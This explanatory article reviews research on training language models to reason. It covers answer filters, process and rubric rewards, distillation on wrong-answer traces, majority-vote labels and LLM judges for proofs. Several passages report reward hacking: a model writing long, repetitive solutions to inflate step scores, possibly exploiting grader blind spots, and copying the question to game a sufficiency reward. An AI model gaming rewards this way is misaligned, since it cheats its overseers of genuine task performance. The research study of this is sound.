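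Most of the eight tasks that Yu and colleagues selected for their near-zero scores involved logic or manipulating data, such as rotating a matrix. Both measures rose on an advanced geometry task, where the model learned to write out line equations and calculate where the lines intersect. The results are therefore weaker evidence about mathematics than about reasoning in general, but they do suggest a risk for maths problems whose answers a model can remember or guess.

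### When a correct step pays off

The theorem compares whole traces, but a model writes them one step at a time. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses when an outcome reward teaches the correct steps. In its simplified model, solving a problem takes S steps, and at each step the language model picks one operation from a fixed set. Training uses only traces that earn the reward, as in rejection sampling.

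Everything depends on what they call the *task-advantage ratio*:

ρ = P(success if the model picks this operation here) / P(success if it picks another)

On average, training makes an operation more likely if its ρ is above 1 and less likely if its ρ is below 1. If the correct operation at every step has a ρ above 1 by some fixed margin, and every other operation has a ρ below 1, training finds the correct sequence. The number of training iterations needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, S, so doubling S would require about four times as many iterations.

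A small example from the paper shows how training can fail. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model then writes two numbers. The best strategy is to write 1 twice, which always earns the reward. Writing 2 twice earns it only when the prompt is 1, and writing one of each never earns it.

Let q be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds only if it writes 1 again, which has probability q. If it writes 2 first, it needs another 2 and the right prompt, which has probability (1 − q)/2. Writing 1 first is therefore better only if q > (1 − q)/2, or q > 1/3. If q starts below 1/3, the correct first step is rewarded less often than the wrong one, because the model is likely to get the next step wrong. The model then learns to write 2 both times and gets stuck at a success rate of 50%.

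Learning can also be extremely slow even when the correct step has an advantage. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to discover which of d bits determine the answer, and any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time. Here the ratio is above 1 by only 1/2^(d − 1), or about one in 500,000 when d is 20, because a correct choice at one step helps only if every other choice is also correct.

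Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems are easier to learn, because each mistake lowers the chance of success and models can recover from some mistakes. This is plausible, but they have not measured the ratio in a real language model, and it is an open question whether anyone can. Their analysis also assumes that the model already has the necessary skills and only needs to learn when to use them.

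### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for better reasoning in a model's internal activity. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions to GSM8K problems and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity.

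The probes worked about equally well on every checkpoint. For one type of mistake, adding 3 to a number, they scored between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the variation was within the margin of error. Across the same checkpoints, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The researchers found that the model's activity changed clearly at the final answer but hardly at all at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changed the model's outputs but not how it represents mistakes internally.

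This is limited evidence against an improvement in reasoning. The model is small, the problems are easy and accuracy rose by only 3 points. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps, so the study would miss any earlier change. Wen and colleagues saw gains within 20 steps, though in a different training run. In a further test, the probes scored 0.98 at the best layer, which leaves almost no room for improvement. A model could also learn to make fewer mistakes without becoming better at representing them.

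### Early experiments with rewarding the steps

If outcome rewards leave flaws in the reasoning, one remedy is to reward the steps too. Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K with a 70B model and found similar final-answer accuracy. Among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% contained a reasoning error when the model started from a few worked examples and trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best model trained with step-level rewards.

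The second model had also learned from human-written solutions. A model that imitated those solutions and was then trained on final answers had an error rate of 3.7%, so the human solutions may account for much of the difference. The error rates are also uncertain because the raters disagreed a good deal. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also got better reasoning from answer labels alone by training a reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, then using its predictions as the reward. This reduced the error rate to 5.5%. The reward model's scores agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset, but it suggests that a learned reward can give less credit to some solutions that reach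 the right answer by luck.

Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH problems and used their 800,000 human step labels to train a process reward model. They used it only to choose the best of many sampled solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. It chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam questions in maths and science, its choice had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

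In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Lightman and colleagues isolated the harm from false positives by training reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from a large process reward model than when they came from an answer check. The researchers attribute this to the process reward model's better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. Labels for individual steps worked best. But they scored every reward model by final answers, so the experiment shows that step labels help to find right answers but doesn't show that the chosen solutions were sounder.

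### Grading with rubrics

Human step labels are too expensive for most training runs, so more recent methods use models to grade the reasoning. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the types of false positive in their taxonomy. A rubric might require a solution to check that a denominator isn't zero. Gemini then graded sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a 4B model to reproduce the grades. During reinforcement learning, the 4B model's grade replaced the outcome reward.

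Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 9,000 problems with each type of reward. On AIME 2024, its verified pass@1024 was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward, a difference of about 11 of the competition's 30 problems. The gap between standard and verified pass@1024 was 31.2 percentage points with the outcome reward and 21.3 with the rubric reward, so even with the rubric reward, about a fifth of the problems had right answers but no sound solution.

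The number of miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for small slips. This is an improvement if the main argument is now valid, but traces with fewer miracle steps can still contain other errors.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training grades and judged the final results. If it has blind spots, the trained model could have learned to exploit them, and the evaluation would not detect this. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, so blind spots probably don't explain the whole gain. They acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of using a strong model as the teacher.

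The method needs an answer key, a strong model to write the rubrics and a second model to grade every attempt. Of the solutions the grader gave full marks, 17.6% were false positives. The grader also stays fixed while the model it grades improves, so it may undervalue valid but unfamiliar methods.

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own rubrics during training, so they don't need a strong teacher. They keep a criterion only if the attempts that meet it tend to have right answers. Adding the resulting score to the outcome reward raised an 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 34.8% to 37.5%, but didn't change a 4B model's accuracy. The rubrics also make training slower.

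The results measure accuracy, not soundness. The method also chooses criteria by their correlation with correct answers, so it has the same weakness as an outcome reward. For example, if dividing by x without checking for zero never changed the final answer, a rule against it would show no correlation with correct answers. The method would discard that rule even though it identifies a real flaw.

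### Using step scores as a filter

Ye and colleagues use a process reward model to choose traces but leave its scores out of the reward. Their method, PROF, samples more traces than it will use and separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. Among those with right answers, it keeps the traces with the highest average step scores. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps either the lowest-scoring traces or a random selection. GRPO then trains on the traces it kept, with the usual outcome reward.

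They compared PROF with ordinary GRPO and with "blending", which adds the average step score to the outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five sets of maths problems. The two PROF columns differ in how the method selects wrong answers.

| Model | GRPO | Blending | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
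| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Blending did worse than GRPO on all three models. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model learned to raise its average step score by writing long, repetitive solutions. PROF makes this harder because it uses step scores only to choose which solutions to train on, and a solution still needs a correct answer to earn a positive reward.

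Soundness improved less than the gain in accuracy might suggest. Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of right-answer traces after PROF, compared with 8% after GRPO. The filter is only moderately selective. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right-answer traces from the untrained 7B model removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed 50%. The filter would therefore reduce the share of flawed traces from 26% to about 18%.

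PROF uses more computing per training step than GRPO because it generates extra samples and scores them with a process reward model. Ye and colleagues report that it still did better when both methods used the same amount of computing. The process reward model adds a new source of error, since it may give low scores to valid but unusual solutions, which are then removed from training.

### Rewarding reasoning that the model uses

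Yu and colleagues tried to fix the problem they had found by adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Adding either one generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded to begin with, the added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

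A short round of imitation before reinforcement learning also helped. On the eight tasks with near-zero scores, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on up to 512 traces written by o3-mini. With 512 traces, SR reached about 0.75 after reinforcement learning, whereas it had fallen below 0.1 without them. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces. This fits the analysis by Barzilai and colleagues, in which a better starting model can make correct steps more likely to lead to reward.

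Both additional rewards require more computation. SR requires two answers from a second model for every trace, and CIR requires the model to answer from about ten shortened versions of its own trace. A model could also cheat on SR by copying the question into its reasoning, which would make the trace sufficient without explaining anything. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question from the traces, and SR still improved. Neither reward tests validity, so a trace whose wrong steps clearly lead to its answer could still score highly on both.

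## How much the filter improves the trained model

Answer filters discard traces that took computing time to write, so researchers have tested whether filtering improves the trained model. They compared models fine-tuned on filtered traces, on unfiltered traces, and only on traces with wrong answers. In most of these experiments, filtering made little difference to the trained model's accuracy. All of them used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to imitate traces written by a "teacher" model.

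### Removing the filter

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build a dataset of reasoning traces. To compare rules for selecting answers, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers to maths questions. For each rule, they drew 31,600 of the answers that passed and fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on them. The table gives each model's average accuracy in per cent on three sets of maths problems. The standard errors are about 1 point.

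| Rule | Answers used | Maths average |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63,200 | 65.6 |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 64.8 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 31,600 | 63.7 |
| Remove answers not in English | 31,600 | 63.1 |
| GPT verification | 31,600 | 61.4 |

No rule beat random selection. GPT verification, the only rule in the table meant to remove wrong answers, did worst, scoring 3.4 points (about 2.4 standard errors) below random selection. But the standard errors come from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so they don't include the variation between training runs that Guha and colleagues also note.

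GPT verification also differs from an answer filter because a language model judged the answers, rather than a program comparing them with a key. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset with model-written questions. The low score may therefore reflect a poor judge as much as the value of correct answers.

Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of the final recipe for their dataset of 1.2 million examples. The choice of teacher model mattered more than filtering, and replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B raised the average maths score from 64.8 to 71.6.

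Their earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, provides a more direct test, because its maths answers had been checked against reference answers. They trained a 7B and a 32B model on the verified data, and another of each on an unverified version. The 7B model averaged 62.0 on maths with verification and 64.6 without it, while the 32B model averaged 83.7 with it and 81.4 without. Verification seemed to hurt the smaller model and help the larger one. Each maths difference is less than two standard errors, but the pattern is clearer in the averages across maths, programming and science. Perhaps a teacher's mistakes harm a stronger student more, but one pair of models at each size is too little evidence to establish that.

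Filtering OpenThoughts-114K with a stricter check made the trained model worse. The original filter used a language model to compare answers. When Guha and colleagues filtered the dataset again with Math-Verify, 83,000 of the 114,000 examples remained, and the 7B student's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 89.0% to 82.2%. Some of the discarded examples were probably correct answers in a form that Math-Verify couldn't match.

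### Reversing the filter

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems. Math-Verify marked 22,222 traces as correct and 25,778 as incorrect. They then fine-tuned each student once on only the correct traces and once on only the incorrect ones. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five sets of maths problems after training with the standard SFT objective.

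| Student | Before training | Correct traces only | Incorrect traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The comparison was repeated with a second training objective, which puts less weight on tokens the student finds improbable. Across both objectives, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. This figure overstates the benefit of training on incorrect traces, since it includes the accuracy the students had before training. The gain in accuracy from incorrect traces was 94.7% of the gain from correct ones. The share was lower for Llama, at 79% with the standard objective.

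The result also held for other tasks and traces. The average difference was about one point on tests of general knowledge, science and programming. Yu, Liang and colleagues also tried a different teacher, Gemma3-12B, and longer traces from Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode. The largest gap was 2.1 points, for the 4B student trained on the longer traces.

The two training sets differ in more than their answers, however. A model fails more often on hard problems, so the incorrect set contains a higher proportion of traces for hard problems than the correct set. The incorrect set is also 16% larger. If traces for hard problems are more useful to a student, the difference in difficulty could hide some of the harm done by wrong answers.

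In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this difficulty. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 traces per problem and, where possible, picked one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They also trained students on human-written solutions where these existed. The table gives the 2B Gemma student's highest accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Problems | Human solutions | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
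|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Countdown | – | 36 | 16 |

Chandra and colleagues mainly found that even a model's incorrect traces can be better training data than correct human solutions. But the filter's effect is the difference between the last two columns. Reversing the filter lowered the student's score by 4 points on MATH and by 20 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers, each used once, into a target number. Two other students lost 16 or 17 points on Countdown.

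One reason may be that a model can learn little from a near miss on a Countdown puzzle. A trace can do all its arithmetic correctly and still be useless because it never finds the right combination, whereas a wrong answer to a typical maths problem can come from a good method with one mistake.

Models trained on the incorrect traces scored slightly higher on GSM8K than models trained on the correct ones, but the two sets were not matched by problem. Chandra and colleagues had only 594 incorrect traces and compared them with 594 correct traces drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the incorrect traces probably covered harder problems.

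### Mixing correct and incorrect traces

Developers are more likely to leave wrong answers in a dataset than to train on them exclusively. Yu, Liang and colleagues tested whether adding incorrect traces helps when correct ones are scarce. They started with between 512 and 5,120 correct traces and added up to five times as many incorrect ones. With 512 correct traces, adding 2,560 incorrect ones raised the 1.7B student's average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

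Each student trained for 15 passes over its mixture, so the one with the extra traces also trained for six times as long. The experiment doesn't show whether incorrect traces are as good as the same number of additional correct ones. But a developer with few correct traces may not be able to get more, and already has the incorrect ones.

The effect may also depend on how hard the problems are. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an 8B model either on correct traces only or on a mix of correct and incorrect ones, using easy problems, hard problems or both. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two years of the AIME competition.

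| Training problems | AIME 2024, correct only | AIME 2024, mixed | AIME 2025, correct only | AIME 2025, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45.0 | 40.2 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| Hard | 45.6 | 47.3 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Both | 44.6 | 42.9 | 32.3 | 32.5 |

Correct traces were better for easy problems and mixed traces for hard ones, but most of the differences are tiny. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the mixed traces' advantage of 1.7 points there is about half a problem. The table suggests that wrong answers to hard problems do little harm, but it is weaker evidence that they help.

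Su and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to hard problems help the student tell valid from invalid reasoning. Since 88% of their training data consisted of hard problems, they left all 1.5 million examples unfiltered. However, it is unclear how the student would learn to recognise invalid reasoning, because SFT treats every trace as an example to imitate and nothing in the data marks the wrong ones.

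Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on maths problems and tested them on twelve reasoning tasks unlike the training problems. They first gave the student about 39,000 correct traces, to match the number of correct attempts a model had produced during reinforcement learning. They then added about 98,000 incorrect traces to match the total number of attempts. This further improved the student's results on the twelve tasks, making them comparable to those of the model trained with reinforcement learning.

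Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect traces helped because they contain correct intermediate steps. But the larger dataset had about three and a half times as many traces, and the researchers found that larger datasets include more of the rarely used solution methods. A trace can introduce a student to a new method even if its final answer is wrong, so some of the improvement may come from having more traces.

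Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) also report in *Learning from Mistakes* that adding wrong-answer traces improved results outside the training domain. They explain this differently, arguing that the traces reduce overfitting by slowing how quickly the student fits the training data. The student's output also became more varied, with 35.67% higher entropy, which may lead it to try more approaches to an unfamiliar problem.

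### Valid steps in wrong answers

The simplest explanation for these results is that most steps in a wrong-answer trace are worth learning. Yu, Liang and colleagues give the example of this product:

(8/4) × (12/8) × (16/12) × … × (2008/2004)

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The incorrect trace rewrites the fractions as (k + 1)/k and cancels terms, but starts from k = 2 instead of k = 1 and gets 503/2. It still gives a student model a useful method to imitate. The fraction-problem trace whose only error was in the final multiplication is similar.

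Chandra and colleagues checked samples of the traces by hand. Of ten Gemma traces with incorrect final answers, six had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning. For a Qwen teacher, the figures were seven and two. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the two training sets differ less in reasoning quality than their labels imply.

One of the flawed traces concerns a student who must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. If the student takes Algebra but not Geometry, two more courses have to come from the other three, which gives three possibilities. In the trace, the student picks only one of the three, which also gives three possibilities. The trace repeats the mistake for Geometry and reaches the correct total, 9. An answer filter would keep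 this trace and discard the one with the cancelling fractions.

To test the effect of bad steps, Chandra and colleagues also asked the teacher to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct-answer traces. The 2B student's accuracy on MATH fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions increased.

| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH |
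|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before training, the student solved 12% of the problems without worked examples, so training on flawed solutions alone made it worse. After training on ordinary incorrect traces, it solved 19%, about the same as after training on a set in which a quarter of the traces were completely flawed. The flawed solutions are artificial, because the teacher wrote them on request, but the experiment is strong evidence that the validity of the steps matters even in SFT.

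### Habits, style and difficulty

Yu, Liang and colleagues propose that distillation teaches students few new facts and mainly teaches them how to work through a problem, for example by dividing it into parts and going step by step. They tested this in two ways.

The first test used the same problems that the students had trained on. If a student had memorised the wrong answers in its training data, its accuracy on these problems should have fallen. Instead, the 4B student trained on incorrect traces improved from about 13% to 34.6%, almost as much as the one trained on correct traces, which reached 36.4%.

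Training students only on problems they could already solve in at least seven out of eight attempts helped about as much as training them on 3,000 random problems, although the answers can't have taught them much. An 8B student had 444 such problems and a 14B student had 643. In a related test, students did about as well with 500 different problems as with 16,000 when the total number of sampled traces stayed the same.

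These results make it unlikely that students mainly learn facts, but they don't show that a trace only needs the right structure. Chandra and colleagues' completely flawed solutions were also worked out in steps, and training on them lowered accuracy.

Chandra and colleagues also emphasise that model-written text is easier for students to imitate. At the start of training, the 2B student's loss, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the teacher's traces, whether correct or incorrect. When the teacher paraphrased the human solutions, accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for the 2B student and from 30% to 37% for a 9B student. The paraphrases were only slightly more probable for the student than the originals, so rewording may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the solutions clearer.

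Ease of imitation can help explain why training on incorrect traces works better than training on human solutions. It can't explain why incorrect traces sometimes work as well as correct ones from the same teacher, because both are equally easy for the student to imitate. The completely flawed solutions were also easy to imitate, with a starting loss of 0.59, but that didn't make them useful.

Filtering may also do harm because, like rejection sampling, it favours easy problems. The experiments are consistent with this. Incorrect traces did nearly as well as correct ones, or slightly better, where they probably came from harder problems. They did worse on MATH, where Chandra and colleagues chose traces for the same problems as far as possible. But the experiments differ in many other respects, and Hou and colleagues' results point the other way. When they removed problems that the model had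 never solved during reinforcement learning, the student's maths results stayed about the same and its results on other tasks improved.

Valid steps therefore seem to be the main explanation, and problem difficulty may also contribute. To separate the two, researchers would need correct and incorrect traces of similar length for the same problems, with human grades for the steps.

### Small students, capable teachers and final-answer scores

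Most of the student models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The largest, Guha and colleagues' 32B model, did better with verified data, which is a reason to be careful about applying the other results to frontier models.

The teachers were also strong enough that most of their mistakes were small. Yu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct, so their conclusion applies to local errors and not to a complete breakdown in reasoning. A weak teacher's incorrect traces could look more like the completely flawed solutions, and filtering would then probably matter more.

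A further problem is that these studies measured maths accuracy by final answers, which would hardly reveal a habit such as dividing by x without checking for zero. A student model could even score higher while reasoning worse than before, if it also got better at finding answers. Chandra and colleagues say they used final answers because grading all the reasoning by hand wasn't practical.

The same uncertainty affects filtered data, because some solutions with correct answers also contain flawed reasoning. To find out which student models reason better, researchers would have to grade the steps in the students' solutions, as they have done for some models trained with reinforcement learning. Until then, these experiments support only the claim that filtering adds little to a student's final-answer accuracy.

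### Why reinforcement learning still needs the answer check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts, and the answer check is its only source of information about which attempts were better. In distillation, by contrast, the filter only selects which parts of the teacher's text the student learns from.

The policy gradient makes the difference precise. As before, π(y) is the probability that the student writes trace y, and q(y) is the same probability for the teacher. SFT on unfiltered teacher traces moves the student, on average, in the direction

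Σ q(y) ∇log π(y)

Training a student model on a teacher model's solutions generally makes the student more like the teacher, whether or not the answers are correct. If the teacher reasons better than the student, the student can improve without a filter.

In RLVR, the student writes the traces itself, so q is the same as π. Removing the filter means giving every trace a reward of 1, and the average direction becomes

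Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1 however the model changes. Without the answer check, the updates therefore average to zero. In GRPO, equal rewards also make every advantage zero.

Reversing the filter, so that the reward is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, would make the model less likely to solve the problem. The same calculation then gives −∇J, where J is the model's chance of solving it. By contrast, SFT on a good teacher's incorrect traces can increase that chance.

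The argument also applies to self-training methods such as STaR. Without the filter, the expected first update after sampling would be zero. Distillation results are therefore a poor guide to how much filtering matters when a model trains on its own solutions.

Hou and colleagues cite some puzzling exceptions, studies in which reinforcement learning improved reasoning under suitable conditions even with random rewards. By the equation above, a reward unrelated to the trace has no effect on average, so those gains must come from something else, such as the limits that the full algorithms place on each update. These results don't show that the answer check is unnecessary.

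Su and colleagues left their SFT data unfiltered, but for reinforcement learning they kept a maths problem only if most of DeepSeek-R1's 16 answers to it passed a rule-based check, because a problem that fails may have a faulty question or answer key. They rewarded each of the model's attempts according to its final answer. They also added a small SFT term that imitated only the correct attempts, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 78.1% to 79.4%.

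## What replaces the answer key when there is none

When a problem has no answer key, as with proofs and many newly invented problems, developers mostly use one of three substitutes.

| Substitute | Input | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Many attempts at a problem with a short answer | The most common answer, which becomes the key | Most attempts share the same wrong answer |
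| Reference-free judge | A problem, a solution and grading instructions | A verdict or score for the solution | The judge accepts a wrong solution |
| Formal proof checking | A claim translated into a formal language | A proof that a program has checked, or no result | The translation states a different claim |

### Letting the attempts vote

To label a problem by majority vote, a developer has a model write many traces and treats the most common final answer as the key. The answer filter then works as usual. The winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not necessarily more than half.

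Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, used this method on a large scale. They used a language model to write about 592,000 new questions similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, sampled 32 solutions to each, and took the most common final answer as the key. About 11 million of the dataset's 14 million solutions answer these new questions, so most of the dataset depends on keys chosen this way. An 8B Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset solved 67.8% of the MATH test problems, compared with 51.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The new questions probably contributed a good deal to this result. In a test with 256,000 solutions, spreading them over 6,500 questions instead of 1,000 raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

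Some voted keys are bound to be wrong, so it matters how many wrong solutions the training data can contain before the model gets worse. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this on MATH problems with known answers by mixing in solutions that had failed to match the key. With at least 256,000 examples, accuracy hardly fell when up to 20% of the solutions were wrong. They also tried using a language model or a reward model to find and remove solutions with correct answers but flawed steps. This removed 6% to 12% of the data and didn't improve the trained model, although a hand check of 20 removed solutions suggested that only about 60% were flawed.

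These tests don't reproduce the effect of a vote that picks a wrong answer. Like any wrong answer key, such a vote leaves only wrong solutions to that problem. Drawing more samples doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

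### When a model learns from its own votes

A vote can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which trains a model on the test problems without showing it their answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and every attempt that reaches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Training therefore makes the model give its most common answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct.

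Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, work out what this does under GRPO. If a share v of the attempts gives the most common answer, the advantages are

√((1 − v)/v) for attempts that agree, and −√(v/(1 − v)) for those that don't

Suppose seven of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, which becomes the label, and one attempt is right. Each wrong attempt gets an advantage of about +0.38, and the right one gets −2.65. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw in training to this penalty on dissent, which grows as more attempts agree. However, the formula gives the same penalty with a real answer key when seven of eight attempts are right, and it then falls on a wrong answer, so the harm here comes from the wrong label. Once all eight attempts agree, every advantage is zero and training on that problem can no longer correct the mistake.

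TTRL-style training, which rewards a model for matching its own majority answer, slightly raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems at first, but accuracy later fell below its starting level. The method worked much better on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the model's most common answer is more often right. In other experiments from the same study, a smaller model trained on majority votes quickly came to give a single dominant answer to each problem.

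### What a reference-free judge receives and returns

A reference-free judge can grade proofs, which voting can't do because proofs have no short answers to count. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) use the simplest kind of grading instructions. They show the judge a question and a response and ask whether the response is correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No". In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues have the judge list any problems it finds before it scores the proof. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

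A developer can build a fine-tuning dataset by keeping only the solutions that reach a chosen score, or use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Graded scores help on hard problems. If all eight attempts at a proof fail, a 0-or-1 reward gives every attempt 0 and GRPO has nothing to compare, whereas a graded score of 0.5 for one attempt lets GRPO favour it over the others. But small differences between scores may be noise, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

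Developers can use an existing model as the judge or train one. Training requires reliably graded proofs, which take a lot of human work to produce. *ProofVerifier* (2026) had several language models label the proofs and people check samples of the labels, which produced 20,900 examples with less than a twelfth of the human work. Its judge learns from a binary reward for the verdict, but such training may not teach a judge to recognise valid mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their judge's results on proofs but not its precision on problems with final answers. They suspect that current models often reward style or procedure instead of validity.

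### How a judge's mistakes affect the kept solutions

The earlier formula for the sound share of the kept traces also works for a judge. Let q be the share of solutions that are correct, t the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The correct share of the kept solutions is then

qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

Suppose an LLM judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 solutions are correct, it keeps 180 correct and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept solutions are correct. If only 50 are correct, it keeps 45 correct and 95 wrong ones, and the share falls to 32%. A judge that produces a mostly correct dataset from easy problems can therefore produce a mostly wrong one from hard problems, where fewer of the solutions are correct to begin with.

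Asking for several verdicts can improve this a great deal, depending on how the developer combines them and whether the judges make the same mistakes. The table applies the formula to three verdicts. In the last row, all three judges always accept the same 5% of wrong solutions, and their other false acceptances are independent.

| Rule for accepting a solution | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct share of kept set, q = 0.2 | Correct share of kept set, q = 0.05 |
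|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% | 10% | 69% | 32% |
| Two of three, independent errors | 97% | 2.8% | 90% | 65% |
| All three, independent errors | 73% | 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| All three, partly shared errors | 73% | 5% | 78% | 43% |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring every judge to accept a solution raises the correct share on the hard problems from 32% to 97%, but discards more than a quarter of the correct solutions. If half of each judge's false acceptances are shared, the correct share reaches only 43%. Judges do share errors, especially when they are copies of one model, so the 97% is an ideal case.

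Taking a majority vote among a judge's verdicts can make it more likely that a flaw is missed. Suppose a judge notices a subtle flaw in 30% of its readings. Over five independent readings, the chance that it notices the flaw at least three times is 16%, but the chance that it does so at least once is 83%. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof if the judge reports an error in any reading. In their tests on olympiad proofs, results improved steadily with more readings under this rule but barely changed under majority voting.

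Their best version has the judge read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven readings, the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted fell from about 34% to 18%, and the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. By the formula above, if 20% of the proofs were correct, the correct share of the kept set would rise from 40% to 54%. This gain is much smaller than it could be if the judge's errors were independent.

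### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the judge

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a judge to grade proofs and then used its scores to train a model to write them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample from 0 to 1. During training, the judge's reward depended on the difference between its score and the expert's:

reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

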